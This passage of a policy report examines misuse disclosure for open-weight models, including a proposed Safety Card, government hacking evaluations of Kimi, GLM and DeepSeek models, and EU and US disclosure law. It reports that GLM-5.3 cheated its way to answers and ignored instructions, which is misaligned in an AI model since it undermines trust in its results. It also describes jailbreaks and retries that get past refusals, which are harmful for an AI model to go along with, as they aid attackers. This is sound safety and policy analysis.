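| 1. Identity and deployment | Version, size, computing power used in training, tools, intended and discouraged uses, and whether others can use the model without monitoring |
| 2. Heritage | Parent models, other models that supplied training examples or feedback, and any filtering of AI-generated data |
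| 3. Alignment | How the developer trained the model's refusals, whether people or AI systems gave the feedback, and who tried to make the model misbehave |
| 4. Observed safety behaviour | Responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks, and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards |
| 5. Quantitative evidence | Optional benchmark scores, comparisons and methods |
| 6. Limitations and gaps | Known failures, and risks that the developer did not test |
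| 7. Derivative models | A notice that the results apply only to this release, with advice on which tests to repeat |
| 8. Related documents | The use policy, licence and technical report, plus a safety contact, a process for reporting problems and a review date |

Chae and colleagues put a model's origins ahead of its capabilities and benchmark scores. They argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other systems shaped it. They also want developers to report observed behaviour, such as what the model did during a jailbreak test, rather than general principles, such as a commitment to responsible AI.

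This emphasis suits companies that build products on other people's models, but it is less suitable for judging weapons and hacking risks. Section 4 has detailed checklists on medical advice, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety, but none on CBRN weapons. Its sample answer for direct harmful requests gives a refusal rate ("Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative"). Capability scores go in Section 5, which is optional.

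A developer could complete every strongly recommended section of the form without revealing whether its model can write an exploit or help someone grow a pathogen. The form also has no place for a capability threshold, the reasons for release or the name of the person who approved it. Requiring a short release rationale and, for each serious misuse risk, a capability score measured with the model's refusals removed would fix most of this.

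Section 6 may be the most useful part for small developers. It has boxes for risks that nobody evaluated, such as long-term misuse, use with tools and behaviour in other languages. Ticking "not evaluated" takes little effort and is far more informative than omitting the risk.

### Why the Safety Card comes with a policy and a licence

Chae and colleagues argue that a model card can inform people but can't set rules for them. A use policy can set rules, but it conflicts with permissive licences, and someone who downloads a model may never have seen or agreed to it. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The researchers therefore propose a revised version of the popular Apache 2.0 licence, with the use policy attached and the model card replacing the usual copyright notice.

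This could influence a business that wants to avoid a lawsuit, but it will do little to deter a criminal or a hostile government. Chae and colleagues also acknowledge that developers will struggle to detect violations. The law is uncertain too, because open-source licences depend on copyright and model weights may not qualify for it.

A developer might also fill in its Safety Card selectively. Chae and colleagues reply that this is harder when the card, policy and licence all have to agree. That seems optimistic, since the same company writes all three and could make them consistently misleading. Their suggestion of outside audits and checks by hosting platforms is more convincing. A platform such as Hugging Face could give well-documented models a badge or rank them higher in search results, which would reward disclosure without making it compulsory.

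### What nobody can supply well yet

Some information is missing because researchers don't know how to produce it. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical challenges in managing the risks of open weights:

| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Training data | Finding which harms filtering prevents; filtering across languages, media and model sizes; predicting when dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data |
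| Training methods | Removing knowledge so that it stays removed; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; stopping it from using hazardous information it retrieves |
| Tampering evaluations | Building rigorous tests; choosing modifications that reveal the worst case; finding the attacks and defences that matter most; testing thousands of models |
| Staged deployment | Protecting the private part of a model split between the user's and developer's computers; making split models cheaper and faster; finding practical uses for hardware locks or encryption |
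| Provenance | Making identifying marks survive modification; tracing models' ancestry at scale; proving how a developer trained a model |

The four challenges in tampering evaluations concern how developers test a model. The three in provenance concern whether outsiders can verify what a model is and where it came from. Finding out which harms filtering prevents also depends on disclosure, because researchers can't compare filters that developers barely describe. The other eight challenges are mainly about building safeguards or controlling access.

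No developer can yet provide a true worst-case result. Most research has studied fine-tuning, and even that method has so many settings that testing every combination would be far too expensive. Casper and colleagues find that no existing toolkit covers the full range of modifications. A developer should therefore list the methods it didn't try.

Claims about filtering have a similar limit. A developer can test whether a particular training set restores the missing knowledge, but cannot test every possible set. It is also unclear how often a large model can work out dangerous information from harmless text. Casper and colleagues know of no tamper-resistant defence against someone giving a filtered model the documents that were removed from its training data.

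No single developer can monitor every derivative of its models. Thousands of new models can appear each day. Current methods for tracing ancestry focus mostly on models with a single parent, while merged models have several, and these methods would need millions of comparisons to map a large platform. A developer can test a few likely modifications before release but can't certify what other people will make.

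A developer could eventually use a cryptographic proof to show that it left certain material out of its training data, without revealing the rest of the data. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computing power, so readers must either trust the developer's description or, as with Apertus, inspect the published data.

These problems don't explain most of the gaps. Developers already know, and could publish now, which version they tested, how many attempts they allowed, which models they used for comparison and who approved the release.

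### Reasons for leaving information out

Developers shouldn't publish details that could help attackers, such as a prompt that reliably extracts weapons instructions, the dataset they used for malicious training, or expert corrections to a dangerous procedure. The Safety Card has space for the most effective way around a model's safeguards. For serious risks, naming the broad category of method there would be safer than describing one that works.

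The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding much less than developers leave out. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of test questions, the date of an outside review or the name of a committee, and it is already widely known that people can remove a model's refusals. Information about restoring biological knowledge that was filtered out of the training data could be more sensitive, because a successful method might be new to attackers.

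In that case, the developer could publish how much of the capability came back and keep the training material private. It could also give the full results in confidence to a government institute or independent auditor. The developer should name the recipient and describe what it shared, and the recipient should be free to publish its own conclusion, including any disagreement, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's assurance alone. A developer that wants to keep its threshold secret during testing could give it to the auditor beforehand, and the auditor could later confirm that it hadn't changed.

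The burden of disclosure is a stronger objection for small teams. Chae and colleagues discuss research on compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices, which found that these can burden companies and crowd out more useful information without helping readers. They reply that people who build on AI models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This only partly answers the objection, because the Safety Card has more than a hundred checkboxes, and a busy developer could complete it carefully while running few serious tests.

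These disclosures differ greatly in the time and resources they require. Naming a contact or saying that nobody tested for chemical risks takes minutes. A single fine-tuning test can also require few resources, but trying many methods requires far more. A team that has only adapted another model could refer to the original results, explain what it changed and repeat the most important tests. For such cases, Chae and colleagues suggest at least a spot-check of key safety scenarios.

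Governments could also share the cost. De Gregorio proposes grants, tax credits or protection from liability for developers that follow good practice in testing, transparency and release. This would help small teams more than a longer form, but protection from liability should depend on the quality of the tests rather than how much of the form is filled in.

Weak models need less scrutiny. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times larger than others, and it would be wasteful to evaluate them all the same way. But a developer should still show that its model is weak. A short entry would be enough if it gave one capability score obtained without refusals and the score of a stronger model that people can already download.

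Size and training cost are less reliable substitutes for that test. Chae and colleagues suggest linking requirements to computing power, benchmark performance or how widely people use a model. De Gregorio warns that limits based on computing power can catch harmless models and miss efficient, dangerous ones. For instance, a small model trained specifically on biology might deserve more attention than a much larger general one.

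The last objection is that disclosure can advertise a capability. Moonshot's exploit results advertised a competitor's, since Constantin's article reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker with enough computing power could discover this by trying both models, so the article mainly saves time. Defenders benefit from it too, because few organisations can test every new model. Developers that advertise their hacking scores can hardly argue that similar scores are too sensitive for a safety section.

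The objection is more persuasive for weapons. A public ranking of models by how well they help with one stage of producing a pathogen would be of little use to most readers and could help an attacker choose one. The developer could instead publish a summary of whether the model crossed the threshold, how it was tested and who checked the result, and give the scores for each stage to a government institute. But if a developer fears that even an honest summary would attract attackers, it should reconsider releasing the weights.

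### How three releases compare

In the table, "present" means readers can use the information as published, even if a detail is missing. "Partial" means readers lack something they need to judge it. "Absent" means the published account of the evaluation omits it, and "unconfirmed" means the evidence is inconclusive. Kimi's marks are based on Moonshot AI's launch post, including Maier's and Constantin's accounts of it. The model card, released later with the weights, may contain more.

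OpenAI provides the most evidence about what an attacker could make from its model, and the Apertus team explains its release decision most clearly. Moonshot most directly compares a model with and without data filtering. None of the three has published a measurable threshold that would have stopped its release.

| Item | gpt-oss | Apertus 1.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results as well as refusal rates | Present | Partial: one combined knowledge score | Partial: hacking only |
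| Safeguard-free testing | Present | Present | Partial: treatment of refusals unclear |
| Results after adversarial fine-tuning | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Detailed methods | Present | Partial: number of weapons requests missing | Partial: test tasks unpublished |
| Comparison models and thresholds | Partial: threshold scores private | Partial: detailed criteria private | Partial: no threshold |
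| Data filtering and restoration | Partial: hazardous documents not put back | Partial: public datasets, but no restoration test | Partial: no amount removed or restoration test |
| Outside evaluation and its terms | Present | Partial: weapons laboratory's findings missing | Absent |
| Release rationale and approval | Partial: review group's reasoning missing | Present | Partial: no approver named |
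| Risks in derivative models | Partial: malicious versions only | Partial: versions without refusals only | Absent |
| Contact and plan for later problems | Unconfirmed | Partial: researchers can request the review report, but plan unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

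## What did independent tests find after release?

Government institutes, security companies and a competing developer have tested open-weight models for hacking ability. The table lists some of their main results alongside what each developer disclosed. Most of the results came out after the weights were available to download.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | What outside testers found | When the result appeared |
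|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | No hacking scores | As good at short hacking tasks as a closed model five months older | About three months after release |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | A third of tasks solved on a private exploit test, reported in October | 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% on average for leading US models | Four days before the deadline for the weights |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Two benchmark scores and several layers of protection | The strongest open-weight model at hacking when tested, with safeguards that were easy to bypass | Three to five weeks after the weights were due |
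| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Exploit-writing ability deliberately reduced | Level with Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, with no refusals | About five weeks after the weights |

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were released, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

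*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, one of the study's two tests, whose 41 tasks use recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 scored 32.2%, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and K3 on none.

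K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench and the 33.3% that Moonshot later reported from its own exploit test measure different things. Moonshot gave credit only for arbitrary code execution, while ExploitBench also gives credit for earlier steps. K3 would have scored zero on the government test under Moonshot's stricter standard.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks. It has about 20 computers and a planned route of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 started with access to the network and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole route in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

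K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence. The network had no defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

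*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports similar results. Irregular found that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches better than the open-weight models it had tested before. On Irregular's harder set of problems, K3 made progress but produced no verified solutions.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 trailed the American models by so much on exploits. If K3 learned partly from the answers of closed models, it would have learned little about exploits from models that refuse to write them. The scores alone can't confirm this.

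### How AISI measures the gap between open and closed models

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models on hacking, compared with six to ten months in 2025. To measure the gap, the institute finds a leading closed model that performed about as well as the new open-weight model and counts the months between their releases.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests models on 70 short tasks and on the cyber range. The short tasks include finding a vulnerability and working out what a compiled program does. They range from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for experts with at least ten years of security experience. Each model gets five attempts at each short task. The table shows the July results, plus the December result for Kimi K3.1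 Pro.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
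| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 4.5 months |

The "four to seven months" therefore combines two results for one model, GLM-5.2, and is not a margin of error. UK AISI has many short tasks and few ranges, so it puts more trust in the four-month figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached the same answer with its own evaluations, rating the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6.

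The true gap may be somewhat shorter. UK AISI did not optimise its set-up for each open-weight model, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. A model may also stall on a range because it plans badly over long tasks, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step. In that case, better agent software could close part of the gap without changing the weights.

AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held". The gap was nearly seven months on the old cyber ranges and four and a half on the new ones, but this may not reflect a real narrowing, because the new ranges have stronger defences and each model had only a few attempts. The figure for Kimi is also measured from its launch as a hosted service, and measuring from the publication of its weights would add about a week and a half.

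### What outside tests add about DeepSeek

Outside tests are especially useful for DeepSeek's models because the Future of Life Institute found no hacking results from the company for R1 or V4. CAISI included three older DeepSeek models in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges. The scores are percentages.

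| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, scored more than twice as high as the original on Cybench, so the two models did not carry the same risk despite their similar names.

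OpenAI asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance open-weight models in biology, but not whether it would do so in hacking. In the table, gpt-oss beat R1-0528, which people could already download, by 6 and 14 points on these two tests. This is some evidence that gpt-oss increased the hacking ability available in open-weight models, though it remained well below GPT-5.

CAISI also published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

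DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The model's low price makes such retries affordable. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one Opus attempt cost as much as 71 V4-Pro attempts. The extra attempts help an attacker only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, and on average it did not get as far as Opus.

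### Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges

AISI's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5, published on 8 December 2026, comes from three new cyber ranges.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models ran in the same agent software, with the security tools of the Kali Linux operating system and no internet connection. The testers switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. They used Kimi through Moonshot's hosted service, without a jailbreak or modification, and it refused nothing.

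| Range | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods disabled | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network with no passwords; one vulnerable website, patched machines and accounts with reduced privileges | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
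| Zero Energy | A network with no planted route and no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

AISI does not claim that the two models are equally good, and with so few attempts, the test could miss a noticeable difference between them. Even 12 failures in 12 attempts at Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. Those failures still put both models well behind the current closed frontier, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

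Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, an attacker would spend roughly $140 for each success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. A real break-in costs its victim far more than either sum. But a company with a competent security team would be harder to attack than these ranges, which had no defenders, no penalty for triggering alerts and no cloud services. Both Doing Life networks also contained an attack route that the designers had put there.

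### Why cutting the training data did not prevent this

Moonshot's report of reduced hacking ability is compatible with AISI's result because Moonshot measured how well the model wrote exploits, which AISI did not test. On AISI's ranges, the model could often use ready-made tools. It mainly had to explore the network, keep track of what it had learned and try something else when a step failed.

These are general skills for long computer tasks, and the extra reinforcement learning that Maier describes probably strengthened them. Irregular had already noticed K3's persistence and its ability to interpret tool output. A model that gets better at repairing a large program over many hours will probably also get better at working through a network.

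GLM-5.3 is a similar case. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all its improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled. Some of the training environments may have involved security, so the comparison isn't exact.

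The filtering also had only a small effect, lowering Kimi's score on Moonshot's exploit test by 9.5 points. AISI's result does not prove that the filtering was useless, because AISI had no access to the unfiltered version, which might have done even better on the ranges. Moonshot could test this by running both versions on a range and publishing the scores. For now, Moonshot's claim about exploits stands, but it does not cover hacking in general.

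### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In addition to two benchmark scores for GLM-5.3, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) disclosed how many software vulnerabilities it had found with the model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company and its partners, including two universities and several security firms, used it to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 of them were medium to high risk.

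Outside testers broadly agree that the model is very good at hacking. In a 17 September 2026 assessment, CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had claimed the same improvement on ExploitBench.

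AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. This result doesn't show how reliably the model could repeat the attacks. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) says it reached some answers by cheating. Cheating can also inflate benchmark scores, so testers need to check how a model arrived at its answers.

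In a warning published by Anthropic on 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on safeguards. They write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious users, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

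Z.ai had described its safeguards differently in August. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The description may be accurate for Z.ai's hosted service, but people who download the weights get only the refusal training, which is the weakest of the three protections.

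Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially if customers think downloadable models are dangerous. Its finding about capability is easy to accept because government institutes with no models to sell reached similar conclusions, but the bypass rates come from Anthropic alone. Its comparison with Claude also reflects hosting as much as Z.ai's carelessness, since any developer that publishes weights gives up the filters that protect a hosted model. Better refusal training would still have been worthwhile, because it would hinder people who lack the skill or patience to remove it.

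Companies that support open models also have interests in the dispute. Newsroom America's report on it (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and now owns Hugging Face.

Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's warning, though what it said at launch addresses part of it. Axios quotes the company as arguing that an open world "must also have an open shield", and reports that Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The two companies therefore agree that Z.ai cannot control the model's use after release, but disagree about whether the help to defenders justifies the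 risk.

### The lack of outside biology tests

Outside tests of biological weapons risk are much harder to find. The government assessments described here cover hacking, and UK AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. SecureBio tested gpt-oss on biology, but OpenAI arranged that work before the release. Spiez Laboratory received the Apertus models, but the published account omits the laboratory's findings.

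Tests of refusals are more common. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the model refuses almost all direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that these refusals are not robust. Refusal tests don't measure how useful Kimi's answers would be to someone trying to make a weapon, and Moonshot has not published a test that does.

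Governments may have tested open-weight models for biological risk and kept the results private, which would be reasonable if the details could help an attacker. A short public verdict would still be valuable, because without one the public has to rely on developers' own statements, which are weakest on biological risk.

### What late tests can and can't replace

Outside testers can do some things better than developers can. A government institute can give models from several companies the same tasks, so its comparisons don't depend on each company's choice of benchmark. It can also repeat a test on the same model years later, because nobody can change the downloaded weights. Repeating tests is useful because agent software keeps improving and may bring out abilities that the first testers missed.

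Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who thinks much of the danger lies in the software that connects a model to files and lets it run code. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face also argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. An outside tester has to choose one such system, but people who download the model will build thousands of others, so a good result in one set-up provides only limited reassurance.

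Some evidence has to come from the developer. Outsiders can't test the version of Kimi that Moonshot trained without filtering, inspect most companies' training data, or find out what score would have stopped a release. They could fine-tune a model to be malicious, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but these government testers mostly tested the models as released. The resulting scores are therefore better read as the minimum a capable attacker could achieve.

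A late test also can't affect the decision to release the weights, or improve the developer's own tests as METR's early review of gpt-oss did. By the time AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the weights had been public for about five weeks. AISI's finding can't reduce what attackers already have, but it can help companies decide how urgently to improve their defences and could influence Moonshot's next release.

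Launching a model as a hosted service first leaves some time for outside testing. Moonshot allowed 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and its deadline for releasing the weights, and the British and American institutes published a preliminary assessment on the seventh day. It allowed about as long for K3.1 Pro, but AISI published its fuller tests more than six weeks after the launch. Two weeks is enough for a quick check but probably too short to test a model on several cyber ranges, make repeated attempts and try malicious fine-tuning.

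A developer could give evaluators enough time by waiting for their results instead of setting a release date in advance. MiniMax has promised to do this with M4, but it hopes to finish the evaluations within weeks, so the evaluators may still be short of time.

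## What must developers disclose by law?

The law requires much less public disclosure about misuse than researchers ask for. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must give the regulator a detailed risk assessment, and the public may see a summary. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but both states set a computing threshold ten times the EU's. China's main rules on generative AI require no public report on hacking or weapons.

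| Law | Applies from | Who has to assess serious misuse | What the public gets about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Nothing under the Act itself; a summary "as necessary" under a voluntary code |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
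| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Companies offering certain services to the public in mainland China | Nothing on hacking or CBRN |

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act requires a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after that cut-off, so the extension does not cover it.

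Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. All open-source developers must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary of training content.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but doesn't have to publish the training data. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists conditions that would disqualify a licence, including limits on the number of users and compulsory commercial licences for certain uses. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify because of its commercial conditions, while DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such conditions.

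The training summary is of limited use for judging misuse risk. Under the EU's template, developers must list the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not how much dangerous biology they contain. Even so, a summary would disclose more than some developers do now. Kimi K3's pretraining datasets, for instance, are undisclosed, which would be hard to reconcile with the Act unless Moonshot has published a summary elsewhere.

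### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are those at least as capable as the most advanced models and able to cause large-scale harm. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that openness brings, but that transparency doesn't extend to misuse testing. According to the Act's recitals, compliance measures may also be harder to implement after an open-source release.

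The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate an equally capable model trained with less compute. A developer that reaches the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that its model is too weak to qualify despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

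Models that deserve attention can fall below the threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, they performed roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The true total could be higher, because the Commission's guidelines also count some of the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Still, gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight release with the most thorough published misuse testing, probably fell below the level at which EU law automatically requires such testing. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot's launch post has no figure for training compute.

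For models above the threshold, Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Information that authorities obtain under the article is confidential, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

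In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in products, to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changes only how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

These disclosure requirements mostly do not apply to derivative models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes an unrestricted copy of a systemic-risk model would not normally have to produce the documentation or risk assessment required of the original developer.

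### What the Code of Practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the text, under which signatories send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a systemic-risk model on the market. The report covers:

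- the model's design, training, abilities and expected uses;
- the reasons for considering its risks acceptable, with the safety margin and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the evaluations, including how testers brought out the model's full ability, with sample questions and answers;
- the safeguards, and how well they withstand attack;
- any reports from independent outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

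Signatories must cover four risks: CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's December policy covers almost the same four.

Much of what researchers find missing from model cards therefore belongs in a document that a European regulator receives. The public gets less, because signatories agree only to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports "as necessary", which gives them considerable discretion to publish little. They may also remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

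The Code exempts a model from the commitment on security against theft if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights. For any other model, that commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them, but the commitments on safety continue.

Several companies that release open weights have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has not signed, and xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, contained no Chinese company. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

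Signing has not guaranteed that developers publish test results. The Future of Life Institute found no hacking or weapons tests for Mistral Large 3, although Mistral is a signatory. Mistral may have given the AI Office a full report, or the model may not count as a systemic risk. The public can't tell which from the release documents.

### How the EU enforces its rules

The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and it has been able to punish violations since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers, which include demanding documents, getting access to a model to evaluate it, and ordering the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

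The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not publish the full list. It is therefore unclear whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai received one.

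In September a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents. A recall would be far less effective for open weights, because it could not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

Staffing is another limit. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, 38 of them on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. They have to read every covered developer's reports, and a thorough review of one model can take several specialists weeks.

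### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The law has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting others modify or copy it.

When a covered developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do when a model reaches one. They must add to their transparency reports a summary of the risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

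This is closer to what readers of model cards need than anything the EU requires developers to publish, but the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon qualifies, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer might therefore leave out the more ordinary case of a criminal who directs the model throughout.

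SB 53 is stricter on marginal risk. A developer can disregard information only if the public could find it in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. So it can't dismiss a weapons risk just because a competitor has already released a model that gives the same answers.

New York's RAISE Act will add little for developers that already comply with California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version uses California's definition of a covered model. Lawmakers also replaced the computing-power test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.
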